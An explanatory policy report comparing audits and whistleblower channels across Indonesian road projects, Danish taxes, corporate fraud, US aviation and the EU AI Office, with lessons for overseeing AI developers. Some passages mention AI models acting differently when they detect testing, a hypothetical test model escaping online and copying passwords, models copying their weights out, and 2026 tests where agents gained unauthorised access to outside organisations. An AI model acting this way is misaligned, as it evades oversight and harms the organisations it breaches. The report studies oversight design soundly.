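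Blurring can go too far, however. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) examines an auditor who receives reports and repeatedly chooses what to inspect. The simplest way to hide any one report is "randomised response", in which the auditor sometimes follows the report and sometimes picks at random. The paper finds that, at any fixed level of privacy, this method forces the auditor to choose almost at random from the first decision. In the invented example, that would push the yield back towards 0.4 and waste the information that reporters took a risk to provide.

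This complicates the first of the four questions, whether the auditor must respond to a report. If the auditor had to open an inspection after every credible report, managers could use the inspection to work out who had reported. They would learn less if the auditor only had to assess every report and record the reasons for its decision, because it could then act later or as part of a wider inspection that would have happened anyway.

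### Village roads in Indonesia

The example uses assumed values for how often people report and what auditors find. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured the effects of audits and of reports from the public in a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for more rock than it laid, or by charging for work that villagers had done for free.

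Before construction began, some villages learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken assigned the audits by subdistrict, so that either all or none of the study villages in a subdistrict expected one. Otherwise, villages might have worried that auditors visiting a neighbour would come to them too.

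Olken measured how much money went missing independently of the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. He also built four short test roads under close supervision to find out how much material is normally lost when no one steals any.

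In the villages without promised audits, 27.7 per cent of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the audited ones. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, but it is significant when Olken includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. Most ways of analysing the data give a reduction of about eight percentage points, though one gives 4.8. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

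The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site. Villages that had already been visited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit. Olken suggests that a 25 or 50 per cent chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit of a certain one at much lower cost, but he did not test this. If he is right, an AI auditor would not need to examine every project to change how a developer runs them.

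The audits still left almost a fifth of the spending unexplained. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular purchasing, which could embarrass officials but were not enough to convict them. Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages. Olken finds some evidence that this was favouritism, though officials may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

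He also tried to get more villagers to monitor the project. In one group of villages, his team sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend such a meeting uninvited, so a village head can normally choose a friendly audience. In another group, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers put the forms in a sealed box, and a member of his team read out a summary at the meeting.

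The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, and where there were comment forms, villagers returned about 140 completed ones for each meeting. But on average missing spending fell by at most three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Villagers had some idea that materials were missing, since their suspicions about the project matched the inflated prices of materials better than the missing wages. Olken's explanation is that a worker who complains about stolen wages may get them back, whereas a better road benefits the whole village, so each person can leave the complaining to someone else.

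The other result is that the forms' effect depended on who distributed them. In some villages, chosen at random, schoolchildren took them home. In others, neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out. Forms from the schools reduced missing spending by about five to nine percentage points, similar to the effect of the audits, though the estimates are less certain. Forms from the neighbourhood heads had no measurable effect. They also came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages, apparently because the heads had given them to people who would be kind about the project.

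Meetings took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or asking for an outside audit, only about 3 per cent of the time. Adding the comment forms made such action more likely but did not bring up more cases of corruption than invitations alone. Olken suggests that the forms gave villagers little new information, but showed those who already suspected theft that many others did too, which made it safer to side with whoever raised it.

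Olken assigned the audits and the forms independently, so some villages had both. But the forms went to the village meeting and not to the auditors, so the experiment did not test a linking rule. It is better evidence about balance than about integration. It shows that audits worked on their own and that reports worked on their own only under favourable conditions, but it can't show how much better the auditors would have done if they had read the villagers' comments before deciding where to dig.

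### Tax returns in Denmark

The Danish tax system uses reports to check tax returns. Employers and banks tell the tax agency directly what they have paid a person, and the agency can compare these figures with the person's return. The taxpayer can't stop or edit the reports. Other income, such as much of what a self-employed plumber earns, has no outside reporter, so the agency depends on the taxpayer's own figure.

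In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties had reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

The following year, the agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves of the sample. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither had any effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to deter. The agency therefore gains most by auditing income that no one else reports, which an auditor who only followed up reports would not examine.

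The experiments randomly assigned audits and letters, but not which kinds of income third parties reported. Part of the gap in evasion may therefore come from other differences between wages and business profits. For instance, a plumber can exaggerate the cost of a van, while an office worker has few expenses to exaggerate. But even a thorough audit can miss cash that leaves no record, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

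The study depended on choosing taxpayers at random. If the agency had audited only suspicious returns, it would have learned nothing about evasion among the taxpayers it didn't suspect. Likewise, an AI auditor that visits only the projects staff have complained about can learn how many complaints were justified, but not how many breaches it missed.

### Who exposed corporate frauds

Employers risk nothing by reporting wages, which is routine paperwork, but an employee who exposes a fraud may lose a career. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to find out who takes that risk. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom, and read about 800 news items on each to work out who first brought it to light. Most remained allegations because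 the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

In 64 of the cases, the fraud came out through the company's own management, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152, in roughly these shares:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
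| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Financial analysts, law firms and shareholders accounted for most of the rest. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, were the only groups on the list with a mandate to look for this kind of fraud, and together they exposed fewer than one in five cases.

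This doesn't prove that employees find fraud better than auditors do. The study leaves out frauds that no one caught and those that an auditor or a manager stopped before they became public, and the threat of an audit must have deterred others. On the other hand, the employees' share may be too low, if some journalists and short sellers had secret tips from employees. The researchers also credit only whoever set events in motion. For Enron that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

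The figures do support having many sources. In their summary, Dyck and colleagues stress that no single group exposed more than a fifth of the cases, and that the groups complement each other. They add that this network of reporters would be much harder for another country to copy than a single institution such as a securities regulator. That is a warning for anyone designing AI oversight from scratch, because a legislature can't create experienced journalists and confident employees by passing an act, as it can an inspectorate.

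Employees came forward despite strong reasons not to. They were never individually named in 45 per cent of the cases they exposed. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. These employees judged that speaking was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have faced worse prospects.

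Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have the best chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In the worked example, this effect corresponds to a higher *r*, the chance that someone reports a real breach. Rewards could also have raised *f* by attracting opportunists, but Dyck and colleagues see no sign of an excessive number of frivolous suits.

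They found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 in response to Enron and similar scandals, had any effect. But their data end in 2004, so employees had little time to learn whether the protections worked.

Auditors had better access than almost anyone else, but they too had a reason to keep quiet. Those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year in half of the cases, compared with about 15 per cent for auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed the fraud. AI evaluators hired by developers are hard to trust because they depend on their clients in the same way. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat later tested a remedy.

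Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud, and this stronger duty may have contributed to the rise. That fits the argument that organisations act on awkward evidence when a rule requires it, but the support is weak. The Enron scandal had just destroyed the audit firm Arthur Andersen, so its competitors had good reason to be more careful even without the new standard.

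### What carries over to AI

A developer's internal hotline closely resembles the Indonesian forms. If managers run the hotline, decide who hears about it and read the messages first, they are in the same position as the neighbourhood heads. An auditor who receives ten mild complaints through it can't tell whether the staff are content or the angry ones were kept away. A channel that reaches the auditor directly, as the third of the four questions asks for, bypasses the managers, just as handing out forms through the schools bypassed the neighbourhood heads. The channel should also be open to the right people. Bommasani and colleagues raise the question of contractors, who may know as much as employees but whom a law may leave unprotected. Including them would strengthen accountability, but developers might have to set up more reporting channels.

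The contrast between wages and materials suggests which AI problems will go unreported. Users will complain when a coding agent deletes their files, because they want the files back, but they gain nothing personally by reporting that a chatbot gave slightly too much detail about a virus. For risks that everyone shares, an auditor should expect few reports however good the reporting channel is, and should spend more of its own time looking for problems.

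The Danish system works because someone other than the taxpayer has the same figures and loses nothing by sending them. Third parties also hold a few facts of this kind about AI developers. A cloud company knows how much computing power it has rented to a developer, and could report this to a regulator as routinely as an employer reports wages. These reports would help a regulator notice a large training run that the developer had not declared. They would work less well where the cloud company also owns a stake in the developer, and not at all where the developer runs its own data centres. They also would not show what the developer was training the model to do.

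Rewards are harder to transfer. A share of the recovered money works as a reward when a hospital has overcharged the government by a known sum. If an engineer reports that a model nearly escaped its test environment, there may be no victim and no money to recover. A legislature would first have to decide which near misses deserve a reward, then pay a fixed sum or a share of a fine.

The greatest difference is that Olken's engineers could dig up the road, which gave him a measure of the truth that depended on neither the auditors nor the villagers. He could therefore tell which of them had helped. The Danish study's thorough audit of a random sample was almost as good. Parts of an AI developer's work allow similar checks. Records can show whether the developer ran a promised test before release, who was able to copy the model, or how many days passed before the developer reported an incident.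 A developer could falsify these records, but each of these questions has a definite answer.

Many of the most serious risks can't be measured as directly as by digging a hole in a road. Experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether it would help a novice make a weapon, and no one can ethically run the experiment that would settle it. A model may also behave well in tests because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Olken had test roads where he knew that no one had stolen anything. Researchers can do something partly similar by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. But auditors who find planted flaws may still miss natural ones, which may be subtler or of a kind that no one thought to plant.

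With AI developers, it may not even be clear what counts as a breach. The accounts defined it in Indonesia, and the tax code did in Denmark. Brundage and colleagues warn that checking a company's claims achieves little if the claims are trivial, such as a statement that the company thought about safety before a release. They would have auditors compare the company with relevant standards, including informal best practice, as well as with its own promises. Two competent auditors could still disagree about what best practice requires.

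All this affects the worked example, which assumed that an audit always finds a breach. If audits find only half of the breaches, every yield in the table halves, and an auditor that follows good reports first still does better than one that chooses at random. But the auditor can no longer tell a false report from a true one that it failed to confirm. It can't estimate *r* and *f*, so it can't know whether the reports are still worth following. A developer could also cite every unconfirmed report as proof that its critics are unreliable. The auditor should record such reports as unresolved and look at them again when a second person reports the same thing or better tests become available.

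## Aviation: inspectors and a confidential reporting system kept apart

The United States has combined audits and reports in commercial aviation for fifty years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects and punishes, while the space agency NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. This deliberate separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes is a *firewall*.

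The FAA's power comes from the certificates it issues. Every aircraft design, factory, individual aircraft, airline and pilot needs one. FAA inspectors check airlines' maintenance, training and records, and the agency can fine a certificate holder or suspend the certificate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) places aviation among the industries where public bodies take a large part in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. But the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees examine designs and sign documents on its behalf.

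### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

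Accounts differ on whether the warning reached the FAA. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) mentions only the warning inside United. Connell (2016), the reporting system's director at the time, wrote in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA had the information too. She later told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), in an interview for its article *Safety through confidentiality*, that the FAA hadn't known what to do with it. If she is right, the regulator had the crucial report and failed to use it.

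The FAA started its own reporting scheme in spring 1975, but according to Connell, it received no reports in six months. The agency had promised to waive most punishment, but pilots were reluctant to send written confessions to the people who could suspend their licences. The pilots' union insisted that someone else receive them. The FAA turned to NASA, which studies aviation but doesn't regulate it, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings 1976). Both schemes offered a waiver, so pilots were probably more willing to report because the reports went to NASA, which could promise anonymity.

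### How a report loses its name

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and may phone the reporter to ask what happened. They then stamp the strip and send it back as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. They remove the names of other people and companies, and replace airport names with "ZZZ". The staff then destroy the original report, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains.

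Reynard, an earlier director, distinguishes two protections in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. "Use immunity" means the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence in an enforcement case. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from radar.

The second protection is narrower. Under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot

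- broke the rule by accident;
- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it; and
- has had no violation on record in the previous five years.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), without removing the names, and informs the FAA of both. The waiver also excludes cases that reveal a lack of competence.

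Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but never without use immunity. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and he believed the original, more generous one would eventually have ended the programme. For an AI regulator, this suggests first promising that a report won't be used as evidence against its sender, and being more careful about forgiving what the sender did.

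### What happens to the warnings

In April 2026, NASA received 9,881 reports and issued 52 safety alerts, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). The alerts go to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. NASA doesn't verify the reports and can't order anyone to act. The FAA says in a circular that it will correct problems "as necessary", but the circular isn't legally binding.

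In the system's first quarter, 108 of 130 alerts got a response. Connell counted 939 responses to 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015, or 42 per cent. Most of the later alerts were less urgent notices, which may explain part of the fall. In about a third of the responses, equivalent to roughly one alert in seven, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert. Recipients disputed the facts in another 22 per cent of responses and complained of too little information in 12 per cent. The complaints about too little information show a drawback of the firewall, because once NASA has returned the identification strip, no one can ask the reporter another question.

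Some fixes are quick. In 2023, NASA warned that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and committed to correcting it by October.

Teterboro, a business-jet airport in New Jersey, took much longer. Departing pilots had to level off at 1,500 feet and then climb only to 2,000, to stay clear of aircraft landing at Newark. NASA received 173 reports about departures there between February 2005 and February 2007, and 95 per cent of them involved that procedure. Connell credits the reporting system with getting the FAA to focus on the airport's departures. Even so, a later procedure produced nearly 200 violations in six years, and *Teterboro* (Shieff, 2024) announced its end only in July 2024.

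Another Teterboro procedure came to the government's attention through a federal employee's disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, which can require an agency to investigate. In March 2011, FAA auditors interviewed controllers and managers and reviewed 45 days of radar and voice recordings. They found that incidents were still happening, and the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the FAA was making significant revisions. Auditors went to the site because of the duty to investigate, and a NASA alert can't require such a visit, but one airport can't prove that the duty works better than an alert.

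Someone also has to look for patterns across reports. In 2006, a Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. Analysts then went back through the incident data and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. One of them told AeroSafety World (2008) that probably no single airline had more than one in its records. The FAA and the airlines have since pooled more of their data, with names removed.

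### The Aviation Safety Action Program

The FAA also works more closely with many airlines through the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The committee tries to agree on a correction, such as retraining the pilot or making a checklist clearer for everyone. If it accepts the report and the pilot completes the retraining, the FAA generally doesn't punish the violation. Tyler Conklin of the law firm Adams & Reese points out that this protection isn't blanket immunity, and it doesn't cover deliberate falsehoods or crimes.

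By 2016, 110 airlines and other operators were running 254 of these programmes, and many sent copies of their reports to NASA. The regulator takes part in the committee's discussions, so it can't easily ignore a report. But a programme exists only while the airline agrees to it. In 2008, American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed because the company and the union couldn't agree on its terms.

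A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret in aviation too. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that reports from its members fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation attributed the drop mainly to the season and safer flying, but acknowledged that people might simply be reporting less.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Both systems were well established when two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In each case a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An investigation published in September 2020 by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, although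 some of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew.

Those employees had reason to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere in the company, factory manager Ed Pierson urged the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running. Stopping the line might not have prevented the crashes, which investigators blamed largely on the aircraft's design.

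This information stayed inside Boeing because the people certifying its aircraft on the FAA's behalf depended on the company for their pay and promotion, and the FAA had not made them independent of it. NASA's firewall, which separates the FAA from the people who file safety reports, hid none of the information.

The FAA also failed to act on what it did know. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Meanwhile, pilots were sending NASA complaints about the MAX. The *Dallas Morning News* found several in the public database after the second crash, including one from a captain who called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".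 Checking the manual did not require the captain's name. A duty to respond would have required the FAA to answer the complaint, but since the agency had let the MAX keep flying despite its own crash estimate, it might well have offered reassurance without fixing the problem.

### The door plug

In 2020, Congress banned manufacturers from interfering with the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, and strengthened protections for manufacturers' staff who report safety problems. It also ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

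Another accident had already happened on 5 January 2024, when a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. No one died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and no one had recorded the removal. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audit planning had not dealt with repeated problems in how Boeing recorded the removal of parts. The FAA had found earlier warning signs itself but had not connected them.

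After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing the factory and limited production of the MAX. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in the audit. More Boeing employees took their concerns to the agency, and in April 2024 an engineer, Sam Salehpour, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had sidelined him for warning about gaps in the fuselage of another airliner, the 787. Boeing disputed his claims about the aircraft's safety. The audit and the disclosures probably reinforced each other, but it took the accident to prompt them.

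The 2020 ban hasn't ended the pressure. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards.

### The four questions

*Must the auditor respond to a report?* It depends on where the report goes. The FAA has no legal duty to answer a NASA alert. Federal law requires it to investigate a written complaint of a violation, but only if it sees reasonable grounds. The strictest rule covers NTSB recommendations, to which the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, must reply formally within 90 days, giving reasons if it refuses to carry them out. Congress could extend that rule to NASA's more urgent alerts without weakening the firewall, because the alerts contain no names.

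*Does the auditor check that reporting channels work?* The FAA does so only partly. It has a seat on the committee that advises NASA on the reporting system. At Boeing, Congress had to pass a law before outsiders asked employees whether they felt safe reporting.

Aviation's reporting channels differ in whether reports can reach the FAA without the company's permission. Airlines cannot stop pilots from writing to NASA, but the FAA sees only an anonymous version of those reports. The Aviation Safety Action Program requires the airline's consent. Boeing's certifying employees were free to contact the FAA, but many were afraid to.

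Each mechanism mostly still works if the other fails. FAA inspections don't depend on NASA's reports, and NASA publishes a selection of reports even if the FAA ignores them. But the FAA provides much of the money for the reporting system, and Connell said in 2018 that the budget had been flat since 1997.

NASA's system is therefore close to balance, while the Action Program is a form of integration that depends on the airline's goodwill. In the Boeing cases, the more serious faults were that certifiers depended on the manufacturer and that the regulator was slow to act on evidence it already had, so these cases don't show that the firewall was a mistake.

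### How far the comparison with AI goes

In aviation, removing names hides who filed a report because thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same kinds of aircraft. There are so few frontier AI developers that, even without names, a report about a failed test of an unreleased model might point to a team of ten. The recipient could remove more details or wait for similar reports from other companies, but that would make the warning vaguer or delay it.

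The FAA's waiver also addresses pilots' fear that the regulator will suspend their licences, which AI engineers mostly don't share. An engineer at an AI developer has no licence to lose and worries instead about being fired, so a regulator's promise not to punish would do little without protection against being fired.

Aviation's reports are also easier to use than reports about AI. A pilot who levels off 500 feet too high has broken a shared, measurable standard, and any near miss that results closely resembles the collision it could have become. With about 10,000 reports a month, analysts can find patterns before anyone dies. AI developers share fewer standards, and no one yet knows which of a model's small failures are early versions of a catastrophic one.

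Finally, aviation has the NTSB, which neither certifies aircraft nor runs airlines and can fault the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Frontier AI has no established equivalent. After a serious AI accident, the public might have to rely on the developer or on investigators the developer chose to let in.

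## The European Union: the AI Office, incident reports and expert alerts

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), both receives reports about frontier AI developers and examines the developers. It has no firewall between these two roles like the one between NASA and the FAA. The office enforces the AI Act, whose strictest rules for developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

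Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, to check compliance if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. PPC Land's *EU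 draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators may get as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines it runs on. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

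This is far more access than outside assessors usually had when Brundage and colleagues wrote about them in January 2026. But Articles 91 and 92 cover documents and models, and do not mention entering offices or interviewing staff. The AI Office would have to ask the developer whether a bad test result reached the manager who approved a release.

### Who can report

*Developers* must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" under Article 55, and to national authorities where appropriate.

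*Downstream providers*, companies that build products on another company's model, have a right under Article 89 to complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. They must give their names, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused developer can get access to it to defend itself. A start-up whose only product runs on one developer's model would hesitate to complain about that developer.

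The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, as Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* shows, so a full panel would need 31 votes. The panel can include information it has gathered on its own initiative, so an outside researcher with worrying results could take them to the panel.

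Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can report breaches of the AI Act through the European Commission's AI Act Whistleblower Tool. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. When the tool opened in November 2025, the law did not specifically protect people who made these reports. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the Act has brought the reports under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

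The main gap is geographical. Many of the people who build frontier models work in California. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and advised the AI Office on the tool, explained in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that an employee there can use the tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation. Their main safeguard is that the developer doesn't find out who contacted the AI Office.

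Ordinary users and victims have no formal channel for reporting breaches of the model rules. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it covers AI systems, such as chatbots, and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out developers' duties for their models. A person harmed by a chatbot may therefore be able to complain about the chatbot but not about the developer's failure to assess the underlying model. A rival developer also lacks a formal channel unless it builds a product on that model.

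### One report from sender to evaluation

Suppose an engineer in a developer's Dublin office discovers that managers cut short a test of a new model's hacking abilities. The documents the developer gave the AI Office describe the test as complete. The engineer reports this anonymously. The deadlines in the table come from *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

| Step | Must the AI Office do it? | Who learns of it |
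|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt within 7 working days | Yes, by its own commitment | The engineer |
| State within 14 working days whether it can handle the case | Yes, by its own commitment | The engineer |
| Ask the developer for information | No, it may | The developer |
| Evaluate the model | No, it may, after consulting the AI Board | The Board and the developer |
| Report back on any follow-up within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | Yes, by its own commitment | The engineer |
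| Request changes, or open proceedings that could lead to a fine | No, it may | The developer |

The AI Office has committed to answering the engineer, but it is not required to check whether the engineer is right. It could meet every deadline by replying that it had decided to take no action.

The order of the steps also favours the developer, because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only where the information it has requested is insufficient. The developer therefore usually learns of the inquiry before any evaluation and has time to prepare an explanation. The office can avoid this delay if it treats the shortened test as a sign of systemic risk. Under Article 92, a qualified alert is one reason to investigate such a risk, but the office can investigate without one.

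A request could also expose the engineer. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the purpose of its request, and managers would infer from a precise question about one test that someone on a small team had talked. The office could hide the source by putting the same question to several developers, or by including it in a long list. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend this sort of deliberate blurring.

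Sending documents carries a further risk, because they can reveal who sent them. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may give others access to them. Once the Commission has sent the developer its preliminary findings, the developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the file without redactions, though they may not pass it on to the developer. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, if disclosure would harm the sender more than it would help the defence. According to AIWI, the Commission promises people who use its whistleblower tool that it won't share identifying information without their consent. The regulation doesn't mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear how the Commission would keep that promise if a document pointed to its sender because, for example, only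 five people had access to it.

Other senders have little more assurance of a response. If the panel sent an alert about the same test, the AI Office could use its powers but wouldn't have to. It would have to tell the Board about any measures it took, but Article 90 doesn't require it to answer the panel. A downstream provider has one stronger right, which applies only if the Commission opens proceedings because of the provider's complaint. The Commission must then hear the provider's views before it can drop the proceedings.

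### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires evaluation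 and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. Because the developer chooses and usually pays the evaluators, this is a central audit only in the weak sense.

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for a first report. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
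- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Signatories to the Code are expected to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and by not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. This is broader than the Directive in one respect, because a systemic risk need not involve a breach of the law. But it is much weaker, because the Code is voluntary and non-retaliation is only an example in it, so an engineer fired in San Francisco would probably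 have little basis to sue.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It matters for frontier developers that this definition refers to a system, though Article 55 is about models, and that it requires harm to have happened.

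Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and copies a company's password file, but an engineer happens to notice and shuts it down before it uses the passwords. On a narrow reading, this is not a serious incident, because no one has been hurt and nothing important has broken. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would probably cover the stolen file, but if the engineer had stopped the model a minute earlier, there might have been nothing to report. The regulator would then not learn about near misses of the kind that aviation has collected reports on for fifty years.

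A second dispute is about whether the Act covers tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption became important after tests in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these cases.

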